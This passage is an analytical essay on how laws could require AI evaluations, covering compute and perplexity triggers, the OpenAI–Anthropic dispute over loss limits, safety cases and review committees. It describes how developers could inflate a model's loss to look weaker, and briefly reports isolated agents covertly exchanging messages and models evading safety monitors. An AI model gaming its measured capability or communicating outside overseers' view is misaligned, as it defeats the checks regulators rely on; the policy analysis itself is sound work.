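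Both state laws face some political risk. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Colorado and the federal government

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required companies to assess the effects of software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would also have given some legal protection to companies that followed the "latest version" of a federal risk-management framework, so the reference would have stayed current as the framework changed. But legislators postponed the law, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the required assessments and relies mainly on notices and explanations to the people affected by a decision.

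The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models with developers and writes guidance on evaluation. In January 2026 it published a draft guide to running automated benchmarks. The guidance is voluntary, but it could gain some legal weight through state law, because SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use national standards. The EEOC's 1970 guidelines also began as one agency's view of good practice, and the Supreme Court gave them "great deference" within five years. A stricter federal system may follow. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* mentions that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people.

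### Compute as a trigger

The Uniform Guidelines had a trigger that employers could calculate from their own records of hiring. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so lawmakers chose something that developers can measure before any harm occurs. For the first stage of training, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half of California's.

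Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can calculate it before training starts, without running any evaluations, and it is hard to hide from an auditor who can inspect the data center's records. Models trained with a lot of compute are also usually capable.

The main weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. A model that takes just over 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, below California's threshold, and would fall below the EU's in a little over two years. Neither law's compute test would then cover it, though it would be just as dangerous.

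In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. Faisal (2026) reports this in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* and adds that outsiders had assumed far more. If Anthropic counted compute as SB 53 does, the law's duty to publish a risk summary would not have applied to most of that year's releases. The EU threshold might still cover many of them. The outsiders' estimates were badly wrong, which is evidence against the idea that they can check compute on their own.

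Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but it will then also catch models that are no longer impressive. This may be acceptable for a duty to test. The four-fifths rule also flagged some employers whose hiring gaps were due to chance, and the agencies handled those cases by examining the figures more closely.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) reach a similar view about a different compute rule, one that limits how much compute companies may spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Counting all of a company's compute would be the most robust rule, but it would discourage safety research, so they propose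 exemptions and accept that these make the rule harder to apply.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that comes closer to ability. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is usually given as a logarithm:

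log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test passage, and p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. A lower result means better prediction. Researchers also call this result the pretraining loss, because they measure it after the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores about .90, which corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the correct next token. A score of .69 corresponds to 50%.

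Perplexity is an appealing trigger because it does not depend on anyone having built the right test. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about .68 to .70, but he does not know which ones, and he admits that developers may not be testing for them yet. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

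Scores on this measure are also changing fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the scores that OpenAI published. Log-perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about .022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about .156 a year after that. A drop of .2 that would have taken about nine years at the old rate takes about 15 months at the new one. If a regulator reviewed a limit every two years, the limit would have to cover models that did not exist when it was set.

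On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and they say OpenAI's own pause in September had "a real competitive cost". As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not propose a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or any penalty.

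OpenAI's proposal therefore has a trigger and part of an evidence rule, but lacks the other two parts of a law. A company that crosses the threshold in the AI Act or SB 53 has to test, report or publish. Under the proposal it would have to stop until it had better safeguards, so an error in the measure would have much more serious consequences.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it alone as a limit. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, which can make it much more capable while its loss barely changes. The table gives the OpenAI figures Kaplan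 used, along with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .90 | 127 |
| o1 | .90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | .90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | .88 | 137 |

A limit of .89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss can show roughly the least it can do, but not the most.

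This is a serious objection to a limit based only on loss, but a weaker one to using loss to trigger testing. If low loss reliably means that a model is at least fairly capable, a law could require evaluation of every model below a certain loss. It would also need another trigger for models like o3, whose ability came mostly from later training. Pachocki had said the limits should use other measurements as well, so he and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines about a rejected "speed limit" suggested.

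Kaplan also thinks a loss limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. Employers made a similar move when they replaced tests that had adverse impact with methods they did not have to validate.

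### How a developer could game the measure

Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without making the model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A model that never writes the letter Z would be nearly as useful as any other, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give zero probability to words containing Z.

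A less obvious version would work almost as well. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of .70, and its developer trains it to give one token in every 500 a probability of one in 10⁴³. Each of those tokens adds about 99 to the sum, so the average rises by .2, to .90, and the model would appear to be at the level of GPT-4o.

Larsen and his coauthors think auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They are less sure about changes that the developer has a legitimate reason to make, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once.

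Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their scores. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's software splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are .90 and .69, and the second model would seem to be in the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this problem, and Larsen and his coauthors think an outside body could easily create one. But the texts would have to stay secret, or developers could train on them.

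They still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because they want AI development to slow down and expect that regulators could improve the measure after spotting the worst abuses. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and could make a sudden leap as soon as it ended.

Kaplan would track, alongside loss, the finished model's ability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, since nobody else can check the figures for unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks monitoring and AI's share of the research deserve at least as much attention as performance. These measures are closer to the dangers that lawmakers care about, but they are themselves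 AI evaluations, so a law triggered by them would have to settle how to run an evaluation before it could decide who has to run one.

The table places the laws beside the Uniform Guidelines.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Evidence the law accepts | Who judges it | How the text can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies are withdrawing | Adverse impact, usually a ratio below .80 | Criterion-related, content or construct studies that meet detailed standards | Four agencies, then judges | Four agencies had to agree; no review date |
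| EU AI Act, largest models, in force | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | State-of-the-art evaluations; the Code of Practice is one way to comply | The Commission's AI Office, then EU courts | The Commission can amend the threshold; the AI Office encourages updates to the Code |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Use for a listed purpose, such as hiring | Tests suited to the purpose; following a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity | Usually the provider first, then national authorities | Standards bodies can revise the standards |
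| California's SB 53, in force | Training above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | The developer's own published framework and risk summaries | The attorney general and state courts | Yearly recommendations on the definitions, starting by January 2027; the legislature decides |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Training above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The developer's own published framework | A new state office, the attorney general and state courts | Annual reports from the new office; the legislature decides |
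| Colorado's 2026 law, from January 2027 | Use of software in important decisions about people | Mainly notices and explanations, with no required evaluation | The attorney general and state courts | The legislature decides |

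## Ways to require AI evaluations without fixing the method

Lawmakers who want to require tests of AI models have to decide how much of the method to write into law. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) divides this decision into how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it. The 1978 agencies wrote detailed requirements and never used their power to change them, but lawmakers drafting AI rules can choose differently.

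### Requiring a claim instead of a named test

A law can name a test and a pass mark, or it can state a claim and leave the developer to support it. For example, the developer might have to show that its model will not help an amateur build a biological weapon. Engineers call the document that supports such a claim a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe its four parts:

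- The objective sets the level of risk that the system must stay below. In their example, this is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, such as that the model lacks a skill the disaster would require.
- The evidence supports those claims, and may include evaluations, expert opinion and forecasts.
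- The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the system and what safeguards are in place.

The reviewer of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Other industries did so after accidents made people doubt that following design rules was enough to make a whole system safe.

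Under a rule of this kind, an employer could have combined several kinds of partial evidence in one argument, which the Uniform Guidelines made difficult. The employer would not have needed special permission to use a meta-analysis.

However, evaluations alone cannot show that a disaster is very unlikely. Even if each trial could stand for a year of use, a developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure to rule out a risk above one in ten million. The rest of the argument has to come from reasoning, which somebody has to judge. Buhl and colleagues accept that reviewers may approve inadequate safety cases, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

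Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the term "paper safety" for safety cases written only to justify a decision already made. They criticize much of the work on AI safety cases for justifying a model's release after the developer has finished training it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends that developers start the safety case before training and keep it up to date until they retire the model. It also opposes turning good safety cases into fixed rules, because the argument has to fit the system.

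Paperwork was a problem in employment testing too, where some employers relabeled intelligence tests as measures of "ability to read". But an AI regulator has far fewer documents to read than the EEOC had. In a statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow them. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could start by only collecting safety cases, and gain the power to block a release if the risks grow. This would let officials learn to review safety cases before much depends on their reviews, though a developer that faces no consequences has less reason to be thorough. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) recommends that developers also use what they learn from each safety case to improve their general safety policies, and vice versa.

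### Citing a professional standard

A law can avoid describing methods by requiring developers to follow a standard that experts maintain. The drafters must then choose between citing a dated edition and citing whichever edition is current. A dated edition makes clear what the law requires but may fall behind the science, while citing the current edition means the requirements change whenever the experts revise the text.

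The Uniform Guidelines cite the 1974 *Standards*, which psychologists have since replaced three times. Section 5C refers to professional standards "such as" the 1974 text, so the EEOC could have consulted later editions. This did employers little good, because the agencies had also written the methods of the 1970s into section 14. A citation that allows later editions only helps if the law does not also contain its own version of the standard.

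A citation to the current edition of the *Standards* would have given judges a sensible rule on validity generalization from 1985, when the new edition accepted it under certain conditions. But citing the current edition also lets a private body change the law. US agencies generally cannot cite publications this way in their regulations, because the federal rules on citing outside publications cover only the edition the agency approved. One compromise would be to give officials six months after each new edition to adopt it or explain in writing why they have not.

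AI has a more basic problem, since there is no settled standard to cite. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the EU made evaluation a legal duty without defining it technically, which leaves that to developers while the methods are still in dispute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that no current biosecurity evaluation has general support, and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, work out what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation. A conference would bring in more independent researchers than a committee of developers, but many NeurIPS attendees work for the companies the law would cover.

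The EU's Code offers some protection against an industry that sets its own standards. It defines "best practice" as what developers accept as best, but "state of the art" as the forefront of research beyond best practice. A developer therefore cannot meet a state-of-the-art requirement just by copying its competitors, although it may struggle to know when it has done enough. Tonowski attributed the trouble with the 1978 rules to the psychological profession, and no way of citing expert standards in law would help if the experts could not agree.

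### Setting up a scientific committee

In 2011 McDaniel and his coauthors proposed a standing scientific committee modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. The FDA asks panels of outside experts to review difficult applications, usually in public, and then makes its own decision. The drug law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, but it does not prescribe one design for every trial, so the FDA has room to change methods.

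Employment testing had a committee of this kind only for a single review. The National Research Council's committee examined the GATB for about three years and found both the drop in validity and the weakness in Hunter's corrections. A permanent committee could have accepted pooled evidence in the early 1980s, lowered the estimates in 1989, and considered the 2022 revision when it appeared. But the council's committee also went beyond the statistics to support adjusting scores by race, which Congress banned two years later. A legislature would do better to ask a committee only which methods work, and to decide for itself what risk is acceptable and what is fair.

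Officials can reject a committee's advice. In November 2020, ten of eleven FDA advisers voted against treating one positive trial as the main evidence for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021. A law could require officials to publish their reasons whenever they reject a committee's advice. They would still be free to reject it, but a court or legislature could see why they did.

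Independence is harder to secure for AI than for drugs, because much of the expertise is inside a few companies. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes publicly funded institutes that would build and maintain evaluations, with legal protection from the developers whose systems they test. The institutes would need to pay leading professionals well. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's rules similarly wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also wanted a separate team to follow new developments, because nobody at the office had that job, just as nobody had the job of following psychology for the Uniform Guidelines.

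The FDA model also needs adapting because AI changes quickly. A drug company can spend years on trials because the drug stays the same. A committee on AI evaluations would have to publish decisions within months, sometimes on little evidence, so it would make more mistakes. It could limit the damage by giving each decision an expiry date.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

The agencies promised in section 5A to evaluate new strategies but set no deadline. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes the "pacing problem", in which law reacts too late to new technology, but notes that law can change its own procedures. A legislature can write a review deadline into the statute or make a provision expire unless renewed.

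The best evidence that deadlines matter is that the recordkeeping rules in the Uniform Guidelines, which had a deadline, were reviewed regularly, while the validation standards were not. Regular review also works outside government. Journals and other research organizations use the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines, a set of open research standards from 2015. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recounts how an advisory board and a public comment process helped produce a substantially new version in 2025.

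For AI, the dates would have to be closer together. The experts who drafted the EU's rules recommended a regular review, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Google went from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon in less than two years. The rules could still be reviewed every two years if a committee updated the list of accepted tests more often.

Evidence about a particular model also goes out of date. Section 5K of the Uniform Guidelines states that there are "no absolutes" in deciding when a validity study is too old. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that the evidence behind a decision weakens at a different rate for each system, so the date for a new certification should vary too. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case does this with a buffer. The buffer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for improvement from further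 training that uses over 10% of the computing spent on pretraining. Once the model has used up the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

An expiry clause can also end a good rule, since its opponents only have to block the renewal. If the Uniform Guidelines had expired in 1985, the dispute between Thomas and the civil rights groups might have ended with no rules. Drafters can reduce this risk by letting only the list of accepted methods expire and keeping the duty to test. If the list expired, developers would lose its protection but still have to prove their claims, so they would have a reason to support its renewal.

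### Accepting evidence from other developers and other models

Section 8 encouraged employers to run studies together, and electric utilities showed that this could work. AI developers could also run evaluations together, but the conditions would have to be stricter because models differ from one another more than clerical jobs do.

Suppose ten developers each run the same 300 trials on their own models and see no failures. If the models all have the same failure rate, the 3,000 clean trials are good evidence that this rate is below about 0.1%. But if nine of the models never fail and the tenth fails once in 200 uses, there is still a 22% chance that all 3,000 trials come out clean, even though the tenth model's failure rate is five times that limit. Pooling the trials is safe only if there is good reason to think the models behave alike.

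The EU's Code allows some reuse of evidence under a test of similarity. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and skip some of the work, if it meets these conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
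- It knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know a great deal about it, so in practice most reference models will be the developer's own. If the reference model no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

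These conditions improve on section 7B, which relied on comparing written descriptions of two jobs, because a developer has to measure how similar the new model is to the old one. The benchmarks can still miss a difference, since a new model that matches the old one on every quick test might be much better at a skill that nobody has learned to measure.

Developers could more safely share evidence about the tests themselves. If one team has shown that its test environment keeps a model from reaching the internet, another team using that environment should not have to show it again. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that teams reuse such findings and test only what differs in their own setup. It does not explain how a team can tell whether a finding still applies. No law should rely on shared environments until that question is answered, because in 2026 OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents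 found a way to exchange messages.

A regulator would also need to know which model the evidence describes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) considers a regulator that certifies a model and later asks whether the company is still running it. Several companies may also offer the same model, as when Microsoft's Azure service hosts OpenAI's models. The paper proposes an identifier that covers both the model and its settings, so that anyone can tell when either has changed.

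Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a medical device manufacturer's plan for future updates in advance, and the manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application. An AI developer could similarly agree with a regulator on which changes to a model would need new tests.

### Keeping the trigger separate from the judgment

The four-fifths rule worked well enough as a quick way to decide which employers deserved a closer look. But the ratio behind it doesn't measure whether a hiring tool works, and New York City requires employers to publish that ratio without requiring them to show that the tool works. A law on AI evaluations should set a trigger for closer review that a company can check quickly, and require a separate, more careful judgment about whether a model is safe.

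The EU's Code partly does this within each company. Developers choose when, during training and use, to run lighter evaluations, which do not have to meet the full standard of rigor. If the results are worrying, the developer assesses the model in more depth. Every covered model also needs a full assessment before release.

Full assessments take a lot of work, which is a good reason to require them only for some models. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. At 20 days each, evaluating 200 models for four dangers would take 16,000 team days, or 64 teams working for a year. Ten models would need about three teams. The experts who led the drafting warned that the EU's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and suggested raising it or adding a measure of what models can do.

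Companies will try to stay below any trigger. Vendors adjusted their hiring tools to pass the four-fifths rule, and AI developers can use less computing power. Lawmakers can set several triggers and let the regulator add models that meet none of them. They could also require full evaluations of a few randomly chosen models below the thresholds. If the EEOC had required validation of a random sample of hiring tests that had no adverse impact, it would have learned whether those tests predicted job performance.

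### Telling judges how much weight to give guidance

Congress never stated how much weight judges should give the EEOC's guidelines, so judges decided for themselves, and the majority in Atlas applied wording that the agencies had already replaced. A statute could settle these points in three sentences:

1. A court shall presume that a company that followed the current guidance used an adequate method.
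2. A company's use of another method is not evidence that it broke the law.
3. Guidance that the agency has replaced has no weight for later tests, even if a court has quoted it.

The third sentence deals with what happened in *Atlas*. The presumption would also have protected employers who followed the Uniform Guidelines and still lost in court. In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can give an agency the power to fill in details, so a legislature that wants judges to respect technical guidance should say so in the statute.

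A presumption can protect a company that uses an approved test even though it knows the test misses something. The statute can withdraw that protection if the company knew of facts that made the result misleading. Proving what a company knew takes time, but developers keep records of their evaluations, and the EU's Code already has them record why they chose a method.

### The case for fixed methods

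Vague duties are hard to enforce. Anyone can check whether a developer ran a named test, but people may disagree about whether it used a suitable one. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a set of test cases for judging compliance with the EU's AI Act, had annotators rate how likely compliance was instead of answering yes or no. This was partly because such judgments are subjective and the Act still lacks the guidance and court rulings that would make them more consistent. New York City's staff missed most of the apparent faults in simple bias audits, so a regulator may struggle to judge long technical arguments.

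Flexible rules can also favor the companies with the most experts, because those companies can write the most persuasive safety cases and their employees are likely to help write the standards. Buhl and colleagues think industry can influence both fixed and flexible rules, since it can lobby over the text of a fixed rule, while officials who review cases one at a time have more room to do favors. Lawyers can also exploit the wording of a fixed rule, as Bryant and Siegel accused the defense in *Melendez* of doing with the Uniform Guidelines.

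A stronger advantage of fixed methods is that they make results comparable. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that without a shared framework for measurement, claims that one AI system reasons better or is safer than another are weak. The history of employment testing supports this. Because the Employment Service had used the GATB for decades, the 1989 committee could see that the test's validity had fallen. If every state had chosen its own test, nobody would have noticed the decline.

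A law can get most of this benefit by requiring every developer to run a small common set of tests, in addition to whatever it needs to support its own claim. The common set will eventually need replacing, and scientists at the FDA have worked on the resulting problem of comparison. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, study medical AI whose developers update both the model and the test data. Suppose an old and a new model have these scores:

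| | Old test data | New test data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 70 |
| New model | 79 | 78 |

Suppose a developer's old model scores 80 on the old test data and its new model scores 78 on the new data. These two scores alone make the new model look worse. Testing both models on both datasets shows that the new model is 8 points better on the new data and almost as good on the old data, so the new data is harder. A committee that replaces a common test should therefore require developers to run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

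Lawmakers could also specify what developers must report before specifying how they must test. Outsiders could then compare the reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that published recommendations on AI evaluation cover what to disclose about a test much more often than how to run it. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gathers public evidence relevant to the EU's Code for people to inspect, but does not certify any model as safe. Reporting rules can also become outdated. Section 15 of the 1978 rules, for example, organized its long list of essential items around the three validation strategies of 1974.

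Finally, a dated rule may be better than none. SIOP decided in 2025 that it would rather keep the Uniform Guidelines than lose them, and the guidelines did lead some employers to analyze jobs they would otherwise have ignored. This is a good reason to keep an old rule until its replacement is ready, but a weaker reason for lawmakers to write a rigid rule when they can still write a flexible one.

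### One duty written two ways

Suppose a legislature worries that AI models will help people without training break into computer networks. A rigid clause might read:

> Before releasing a covered model, a developer shall test it on the 200 tasks of the Network Intrusion Benchmark, 2026 edition, allowing one attempt at each task. The developer may release the model if it completes fewer than 40 tasks.

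The benchmark is invented. An adaptable clause needs more words:

A law could require developers to show that a covered model, with its safeguards, does not give people without expert training substantial help in breaking into defended computer networks. They would have to show this before release and every 12 months while the model is available, using a method that suits the claim and trying to draw out the model's abilities at least as hard as a determined misuser would. A scientific committee would publish a list of accepted methods and review it every six months, and a method would leave the list after 12 months unless the committee renewed it. Courts would presume that a listed method suits the claim, unless the developer knew of facts that made its result misleading. A developer could use another method if it explained in writing why that method is at least as informative. Every developer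 would also have to run the committee's common tests and publish the scores.

In the first year, the two clauses could have the same effect. If the committee lists the benchmark with the same pass mark, a developer whose model completes 24 of the 200 tasks can release the model under either clause.

A year later, researchers discover that several copies of a model do much better when they work together and share notes. The developer's next model completes 30 tasks with one attempt at each, but 110 when five copies cooperate. Under the rigid clause, the developer can still release the model because 30 is below the limit of 40. Running the better test gives the developer no legal benefit, and someone who later sues it could use the result as evidence. The clause stays the same until the legislature amends it.

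Under the adaptable clause, the developer loses the presumption as soon as it knows about the 110 tasks, even before the committee acts. The committee can drop the old method at its next review. The developer must also retest the first model within a year of its release, this time accounting for cooperating copies.

The developer can no longer argue that the new model lacks the ability, so it argues that its safeguards keep the model from helping novices. To support this, it runs a randomized trial in which 240 untrained volunteers try to break into a practice network, half using the model with its safeguards and half working without the model. Of the 120 with the model, 20 succeed, compared with 14 of the 120 without it.

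Unlike the rigid clause, the adaptable clause allows for this evidence, but the committee has to decide how to interpret the evidence. The success rate rose from about 12% to 17%, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. If the committee asked only whether the increase was statistically significant, the model would pass, and it would pass even more easily in a smaller trial. Small samples hurt employers under the Uniform Guidelines, because an employer had to find a significant correlation, but they would help a developer that only had to avoid finding a significant harm.

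The committee should ask instead how large an increase the trial can rule out. In this trial, the plausible range runs from a drop of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 14. If the committee had defined substantial help as a rise of more than 10 points, the trial would not have supported the developer's claim. If the model really gave no help, a trial would need about 170 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of ruling out a 10-point rise. If the model raised the success rate by 5 points, the trial would need about 770 in each group for the same chance.

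The committee could also require the developer to register its plan before the trial, so that it cannot measure several outcomes and report only the one that looks best. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* predicts that requirements like this will become formal as the field matures, and describes its own list as a starting point. The committee could adopt the registration requirement at its next review without asking the legislature.

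The adaptable clause still depends on the government to staff the committee. If it left the seats empty, the accepted methods would drop off the list within a year, and each developer would have to persuade a regulator or a judge without an accepted method. Officials could still enforce the rigid clause as written, even if its benchmark by then revealed little about the danger.
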